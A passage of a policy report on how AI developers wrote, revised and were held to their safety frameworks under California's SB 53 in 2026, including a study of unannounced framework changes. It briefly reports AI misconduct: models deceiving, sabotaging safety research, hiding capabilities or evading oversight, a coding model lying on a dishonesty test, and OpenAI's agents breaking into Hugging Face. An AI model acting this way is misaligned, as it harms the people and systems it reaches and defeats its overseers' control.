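
The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also predates SB 53. OpenAI (2025) had wanted California to accept it in place of state requirements. Developers can sign the code as a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), companies that sign must maintain a safety and security framework and send every update to the EU's AI Office. For each systemic risk they identify, they must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also write a report on each covered model.

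SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions, whereas OpenAI publishes only a summary of its EU framework. The EU code leads developers to cover harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention this risk, so a chapter on it suggests that the developer wrote the document at least partly for Europe.

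### Which document serves as each developer's framework?

SB 53 does not specify a title for the framework, and the state keeps no public list, so the table relies on what the companies published and how they described it.

| Developer | Policy in place on January 1, 2026 | Published in 2026 | Type of document | Does the developer link it to SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 19, 2025) | Revised versions up to July | New, beside a voluntary policy | Yes |
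| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (December 30, 2025) | New version on June 30 | Renamed voluntary policy | Yes in December, not in June |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 | New, beside a voluntary policy | Yes, from May |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 on April 17 | Revised voluntary policy | Not explicitly |
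| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, probably in April | Renamed and revised voluntary policy | Not explicitly |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear | Voluntary policy | Unclear |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Unclear | Voluntary policy | Unclear |

xAI finished its document two days before the deadline. The opening closely follows the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) had issued in August 2025, down to the sentence about wanting to "better understand the universe". In the December version, xAI (2025) added a reference to catastrophic risks, quoted the law's definition of them and declared that the document complied with SB 53. It also attached a disclosure about training data that a different California law requires.

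The next version, from June 2026, has the same title but uses the vocabulary of the EU code and does not mention the California law (xAI, 2026). It has probably replaced the December version for both purposes, but xAI does not explain how the two relate.

Google's September 2025 policy was in place when SB 53 took effect. The next version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), does not name the California law in its overview or statement of scope. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member of the research group GovAI, concludes that Google does not appear to have created a separate compliance document. The post also notes that the framework now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind". This may be because the legal duties fall on the wider company, but Google has not confirmed it.

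Meta described its earlier policy as in line with the commitments it had signed in Seoul. The policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control, which is part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Meta added loss of control when it renamed the policy. The only available date for the new version comes from a minor website, CalcSnippets, whose article *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign* refers to a Meta post of April 8, 2026. If that date is right, Meta relied for the first 14 weeks of the year on a policy that probably did not fully meet the law's requirements.

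Several passages in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* closely resemble SB 53, although Meta does not name the law in them. The company promises to explain redactions, to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to give authorities summaries of risk from internal use. Meta's lawyers probably had SB 53 in mind.

There is less evidence about Microsoft and Amazon. Both had policies before 2026, but it is unclear whether either company has designated its policy as an SB 53 framework. (Microsoft's policy coincidentally has the same name as OpenAI's later document.) Zhu, who collected the public versions of all twelve companies' policies, found two labeled versions from Microsoft but only one from Amazon. Amazon therefore probably did not write a new version for California, unless it replaced the text without changing the label.

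Brookings did not name Amazon among the companies likely to be covered. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, but it is uncertain whether the company has trained a model above the computing threshold. Nvidia's position is similar. If Nvidia is covered, it would need to add to the policy it had before SB 53 took effect, because METR found no capability thresholds in that policy.

### Anthropic's two documents

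Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, the risk that a model sabotages work or escapes control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes the tiers Anthropic uses to assess models and how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

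The older document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. Anthropic said the policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Its central idea was a set of promises to apply a specified safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability.

By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing its voluntary policy and its compliance framework side by side. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. The framework covered a wider range of threats in some respects, including cyberattacks, nuclear threats and manipulation. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which it lists among the ways it meets its voluntary commitments. In these reports, it decides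 whether to continue development and deployment in light of the risks. Independent outsiders may review the reports.

Gallagher argues that Anthropic's binding framework is much thinner than the voluntary one because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them. If so, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied, but only because the framework is easy to comply with. Anthropic says more favorably that the framework explains its approach to mitigations. Both accounts can be true, because a company can describe how it chooses safeguards without promising a particular safeguard at a particular tier.

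When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. This is true of commitments in the framework, because Anthropic must justify any material change to it. The law does not protect commitments in Anthropic's voluntary policy in this way, so in February 2026 the company was able to remove that policy's central promise to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. It did so openly, publishing a marked-up copy that showed every edit.

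### What served as OpenAI's framework before May 2026?

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on its website on May 28, 2026. OpenAI describes it as both its frontier AI framework under the California law and the public summary of its EU framework. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States and an Irish subsidiary for compliance in Europe. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates.

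By then, SB 53's duties had been in force for 147 days. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy for severe risks, probably served as its SB 53 framework during that time. The best evidence is the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made the Preparedness Framework's commitments legally binding. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance with SB 53 and disputed the meaning of an ambiguous passage in the policy. If a different document had been its legal framework, OpenAI could have ended the argument more simply by saying so, but Nolan does not report that it did.

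This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI does not seem to have publicly named the Preparedness Framework as its SB 53 framework. But the alternative, that OpenAI had no framework until May, is less plausible. OpenAI would have failed to meet the law's most basic requirement for almost five months, and its critics would probably have noticed.

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework when it published the new document. The company said the older policy is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. The two documents overlap, and OpenAI says that together they describe its practices.

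At the time of the August 2026 training pause, OpenAI was concerned that its Astra model might have reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level. OpenAI had by then designated a different document under SB 53, so ignoring the Preparedness Framework would probably not have been unlawful in itself. This makes SB 53 an even weaker explanation for the pause.

### What the split does to enforceable promises

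If a developer has a single policy and designates it as its SB 53 framework, breaking any commitment in it can lead to a penalty. If the developer moves its detailed promises into a voluntary document, the state can no longer enforce them through the duty to follow the framework, but it can still use the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could violate that ban by knowingly and falsely announcing that it had followed its voluntary policy, but probably not by openly abandoning the policy.

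OpenAI's two frameworks treat model development differently. The Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Frontier Governance Framework has a similar top tier for cyberattacks but no equally direct rule about development. In that document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and says it may approve continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable.

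If OpenAI had continued training a Critical model without those safeguards in March 2026, the Attorney General could probably have alleged a breach of the framework. In September, the state would have needed a more difficult argument. It might have argued that the rule about acceptable risk implies the same duty, or that the Preparedness Framework is still partly binding because the new document refers readers to one of that framework's appendices for details on deployment governance. It is unclear whether a court would accept either argument.

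Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping the documents separate. A company can set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and revise them as it learns, without risking a penalty. Strict promises can also distort judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

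The GovAI post nevertheless calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one document. But a single document does not guarantee firm commitments. Google recommends specific levels of security for models that reach dangerous capability levels, but allows itself to proceed if it "otherwise assess[es]" that the security is adequate. It can consider whether other companies' models have similar capabilities and weaker protection. This rule is formally binding, but an outsider would struggle to prove that Google had broken it.

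xAI's renamed policy made unusually specific promises binding. In August 2025 the company set a limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. One week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. At that time, the only consequence was criticism. The December framework contained the same limit, along with a rule that models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If xAI had released a covered frontier model with a 71.9% score in early 2026, it would have risked a penalty of up to $1 million.

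Neither number appears in xAI's June 2026 version. xAI may have removed them because SB 53 attached a penalty to them, but the company was also rewriting the document in terms of the EU code, so its motive is uncertain. xAI's promises became less specific even though it had only one document. The precision of the binding text seems to matter at least as much as the number of documents.

### Risks from internal use

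An unreleased model can cause harm, for example if it gains access to systems it should not reach. The California Legislature therefore required frameworks to cover developers' internal use of their models. Google, OpenAI and xAI address this topic very differently.

| Developer | Which internal risks the framework addresses | What the developer commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Mainly models that could evade human control or greatly speed up AI research | Review high-risk internal deployments before they begin |
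| OpenAI | Circumvention of oversight, "in some cases" | Apply its general process for assessing and reducing risk |
| xAI, December 2025 | Catastrophic risks such as evading oversight | Review them before extensive internal use |
| xAI, June 2026 | No specific passage on internal use | General rules about developing and using models |

Google describes the most detailed process for handling misalignment risk. It tracks whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including in high-risk internal deployments, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the higher levels, which concern automated AI research, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk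 is acceptable.

Google requires safeguards against biological or cyber misuse only before external deployment. For internal use, it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to handle the risk of employees misusing an unreleased model.

OpenAI addresses a narrower set of risks from internal use than the statute does. The law covers catastrophic risks from internal use in general and gives a model circumventing oversight as one example. For internal use, OpenAI's assessment process covers only that example, and only "in some cases", which its statement of scope does not define. An employee using an unreleased model to help design a weapon would seem to fall outside the process, though OpenAI's access controls and monitoring for insider threats would still apply.

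xAI devoted one sentence to the subject in December, promising to review catastrophic risks before "extensive rollout" inside the company. It gave no threshold, test or decision-maker for that review. The June version commits xAI to using a model only if the risks are acceptable, which could include internal use, but doesn't discuss the subject separately.

Because SB 53 sets no minimum standard, even a short answer may be lawful. This weakness matters in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, less than two months after OpenAI published its framework.

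### Did transparency reports accompany the new models?

For the transparency reports SB 53 requires, developers have mostly continued to use the system cards and model cards they were already publishing.

| Release in 2026 | Document known to have accompanied it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February) | System card |
| Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google, February) | None of its own; Google cited an earlier model's evaluations |
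| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February) | Model card |
| Muse Spark (Meta, April) | Safety and preparedness report |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) includes the kind of risk information that the law requires. OpenAI reported that it was treating the model as highly capable in biology, but that the model did not reach that level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also explained why it had not applied certain safeguards, and the Midas Project drew on this explanation for its complaint. The report served its purpose in that respect, because outsiders could compare OpenAI's decision with its policy.

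OpenAI's later framework makes the role of system cards less clear. The company equates SB 53's transparency reports with the model reports it prepares under the EU code, then adds that it "also" publishes details in system cards or other reporting. If the model reports are confidential, the public system card has to meet California's requirement by itself, including basic facts such as supported languages and a way to contact the developer.

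Google's Deep Think update is the least clear case. On February 12, Google released a new version of this reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

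If Gallagher is right, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its card. On Google's account, SB 53 would have required a report only if the update substantially modified the existing model. The act does not define a substantial modification, and a large jump on one benchmark does not settle whether this update was one. Gallagher points out that Google had already promised in its framework to run new evaluations for updates with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. In the April version, Google kept that test but added the condition that it must also believe the improvement could undermine its earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable. Google can therefore decide that even a large improvement needs no new assessment.

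For the major releases later in 2026, the companies' general commitments are easier to confirm than their compliance in each case. Anthropic says it publishes a system card, model card or addendum with each new model family. Meta promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, including evaluation results and the reasons for deployment. In its December framework, xAI wrote only that it "may" publish benchmark results and other information, and that it would share results with "relevant audiences". SB 53 requires more, because large developers must publicly release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

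## Did the frameworks become stronger or clearer?

The frameworks became broader after SB 53 took effect, but probably not much stronger. Developers also did not get better at telling readers what they had changed. In the 2026 revisions that have been studied closely, developers added about as many commitments as they weakened or removed. When they altered an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. In their own explanations, developers clearly identified only about a third of the changes.

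### Where the frameworks stood in late 2025

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks' quality appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the topic, 50% if it covered the topic with important gaps, and 100% if the coverage was exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than a firm commitment such as "we will".

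Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since other industries took decades to develop these practices. But a company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have done much better without inventing anything. The most common gaps were:

- Nine of the twelve developers scored 0% on looking for risks they had not already identified, and the rest scored at most 10%.
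- No developer defined the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.
- No developer scored above 50% on committing to stop development if its safeguards proved inadequate.
- Seven developers scored 0% on internal audits, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail.

These scores measure written commitments, so a developer could score well with a badly designed process, or poorly despite careful work that it never described. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its new document for SB 53 because they considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

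Some developers loosened their policies before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that in August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The following month, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had referred to progress accelerating "e.g. 2x" from 2020–2024 rates, but now refers only to "historical rates".

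### Grades before and after the law took effect

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded frameworks before and after January 1, 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to November 8, 2025, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to June 3, 2026. Both used SaferAI's four indicators, which match the four areas above. Outside experts reviewed the evidence, weighted the indicators as they saw fit and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged.

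| Developer | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute grade, late 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Two grades rose one step, two fell one step and one stayed the same. On the usual scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points, the average for these five developers barely changed, from 1.90 to 1.94.

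A one-step change in a grade may not mean much. Two of the eight panelists left between the editions and a new one joined. Alibaba Cloud's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D- even though it still had no framework, and reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. Sneha Revanur, a panelist for both editions, founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. The 2026 grades don't reflect the framework that xAI published at the end of June, which came too late to be included.

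The reviewers' written comments are more informative than the grades. The reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisers, and that nobody at Google DeepMind outside its executive leadership clearly had the power to stop a deployment. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at dangerous capability levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. SB 53 does not replace those commitments, because it does not require developers to promise a pause.

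### How to measure a silent revision

Each grade applies to a document at one point in time. In September 2026, Zhu examined how frameworks change and how much a reader would learn about each change from the developer's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post.

The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. The commitments ranged from a firm "must" to a loose "may". Zhu matched commitments between the older and newer versions and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each one. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counted as a weakening.

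A change was material if it affected at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how firmly the developer is bound
- what the developer discloses, and to whom
- what the developer must do after a particular result

Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. Zhu then classified each material change according to the developer's account:

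- An announced change is one where a reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For example, Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- A partly announced change is one where the account points to the commitment, or to a group of commitments, without giving the direction or substance. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".
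- A silent change is one that the account does not identify at all. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Its next version had only an optional clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

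Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's revision contained 21 material changes, of which 3 were announced, 5 were partly announced (mentioned only vaguely) and 13 were silent. Its strict rate, which counts the partly announced changes as silent, was 18 ÷ 21, or 86%. Its lenient rate, which counts only the fully silent changes, was 13 ÷ 21, or 62%.

### What the developers left out

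Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. They contained 392 material changes, of which 64% counted as undisclosed under the strict measure and 30% under the lenient one.

| Revision | Later version published | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Before 2026 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
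| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Long explanations did not reliably cover more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet by the strict measure it did not mention two-thirds of the changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, but eight revisions are too few to estimate that relationship well.

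xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so they have no silent revision rate. Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10.

Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Zhu found that 75% of these changes weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share falls to 48% when the 173 commitments that developers added are included. The lower figure is probably too favorable to developers, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do also counts as an added commitment.

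Developers were also less likely to explain weakenings clearly than strengthenings, although they mentioned both about equally often. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, which is too close to show a difference. Zhu does not conclude that developers were hiding anything, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe what they have added.

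### How reliable are these numbers?

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then recoded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with the original coding on which changes were material, but less closely on how well the developer had announced them. Agreement there was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions. The study would have been better with a model from another company, especially since Anthropic's own policies were among the documents.

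After Zhu rechecked 249 disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. On the recoded sample, the two other models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in the original coding. "Somewhat more than half" is therefore a safer estimate of the strict rate than exactly 64%.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Every change has equal weight, so abandoning a promise to pause counts the same as holding a meeting less often. Without similar figures for other industries, it is hard to tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

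### Did anything change on January 1, 2026?

On the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, compared with 67% in the five completed afterward. On the lenient measure, the share rose from 23% to 35%. One would hope that a transparency law would reduce silent changes, but these increases are very weak evidence that SB 53 made disclosure worse.

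Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Meta and Microsoft had no earlier revision to compare with. The later group also includes Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is not its SB 53 framework, and a policy from Naver, a South Korean company that is not among the developers thought likely to be covered. That leaves three revisions of documents that SB 53 probably governs.

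The seven-point difference could also easily be due to chance. If all 392 changes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about five points. The real uncertainty is larger because changes within one revision are not independent. The same people usually write the whole changelog, so one careless team can produce dozens of silent changes.

Revisions made since the start of 2026 look slightly better on content than earlier ones. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72% afterward. Developers also added 121 commitments in the later revisions, compared with 52 in the earlier ones. With additions included, weakenings fell from 58% to 41% of all material changes. This shift is consistent with a law that lists topics for developers to cover, but the EU's code of practice could have had the same effect. Meta alone also made 57 of the 121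 later additions.

Developers may have stopped the bad practice of replacing a framework file with changed text under the same version label. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its policy's scope so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the frontier. All nine replacements happened by August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law is unlikely to be the reason there were no more.

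### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example of a developer weakening its commitments. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had the required security. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. It can resume if it no longer believes it has that lead. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

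Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer easily show that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies gave unclear results.
- Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
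- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

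The argument is strongest for safeguards that no company can build alone, and weaker for those that a company can afford but its rivals skip. Anthropic reported that it had introduced ASL-3, its existing higher level of protection, at reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve those safeguards. The weakening therefore matters mainly for more capable future models.

Outside opinion was mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse. One Future of Life Institute reviewer thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone involved with the policy, pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. This is true, but it also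 means that a voluntary promise offers little protection once keeping it becomes expensive.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Readers can learn more about what the company is doing, but they can hold it to fewer firm commitments.

Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It explained at length why it dropped the pause commitment, but 27 changes were unannounced even by the lenient measure. One removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved commitments about security audits into the company's SB 53 framework without telling readers where to find them.

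Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic published a marked-up copy of this revision. Zhu found marked-up copies for five other revisions but not for this one. If Anthropic did publish one, readers could see every edit, and the revision should not count toward the silent revision rate. Leaving it out would lower the overall strict rate only from 64% to 63%.

The panel's grade for Anthropic's framework rose despite these changes, while Google DeepMind's fell after a revision that strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. The two measures can differ because the panel graded each framework's overall quality, while Zhu counted changes. Anthropic started with more detailed commitments than its competitors, so it could weaken many of them and still compare well.

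### Why developers can explain a change without listing it

When a developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to justify the change. The justification has to explain why the framework changed, but it does not have to identify which commitments changed or whether each became stronger or weaker.

Suppose a developer raises two danger thresholds, drops an outside audit and adds a new monitoring program. It could write that it had "updated our thresholds and oversight to reflect new evidence". That reason may well satisfy the law, but a reader would not learn from it that the thresholds were higher or that the audit was gone.

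According to the March 2026 changelog entry for its SB 53 framework, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry does not indicate whether the new tiers are stricter. Anthropic had also removed the earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers without a saved copy could not check this. Yet Anthropic exceeds SB 53's requirements by promising a changelog as well as a justification.

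Microsoft's statement about its "update cadence" has the same problem, and it also suggests how regulation could weaken a framework. SB 53 and the EU code require a review only once a year, and Microsoft cited regulatory obligations when it moved to that slower schedule. It did not name a law, but this is the study's clearest sign that a developer may have treated a legal minimum as a target.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The EU code comes closer to this than SB 53 does, because its signatories must include a changelog with each update, explaining how and why the framework changed. However, a vague changelog can still meet that requirement.

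A marked-up copy would be an easy alternative, since software can produce one in seconds. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while its written summaries omitted two of them by the strict measure. But a marked-up copy shows every edit without identifying the important ones. Readers can manage this with a revision like Anthropic's, which had fifteen marked passages, but it is much harder with a complete rewrite like Meta's. California officials could also compare the versions themselves if they save each one before the developer replaces it.

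## Have developers been held to their frameworks?

California is not known to have penalized any developer for violating its own framework. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of doing so in February 2026 and again in September, and OpenAI denied it both times. The state sued OpenAI in November, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the suit appears to rely on older laws about business practices and public nuisance. A state official had concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

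### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which was probably OpenAI's binding framework at the time. A model at that level could help someone do significant damage by hacking, especially if they automated the attacks.

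According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI argued that the model didn't need these safeguards. In the safety report it released with the model, the company wrote that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group.

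The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model was also highly autonomous. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed, writing that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the company still had to judge the model's autonomy correctly, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason for doubt but not proof, because a top-ranked model could still fall short of OpenAI's threshold.

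The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. SB 53 gives this argument some support, because if the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI may have had to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days.

Good faith might not protect OpenAI either. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes an exemption for reasonable good-faith statements, but the exemption applies only to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow a framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI honestly misread its own policy and still violated the law.

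The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling, settlement or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is known. OpenAI published a new framework in May, so the disputed wording may no longer bind it, but the change would not excuse any violation in February.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint concerned OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework and alleged at least three violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In the framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then assigns the model one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier determines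 which safeguards it applies.

OpenAI's next three major releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards contained no such tiers. OpenAI instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This answers only part of the complaint. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so following it could not have covered that risk.

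The September complaint is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the system cards. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately or not at all. If it never assigned them, it probably broke a binding promise. If it assigned them privately, it may have kept that promise, although SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model.

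The possible penalty depends on how a court would count violations. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if each release were one violation, or at most $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counted separately.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

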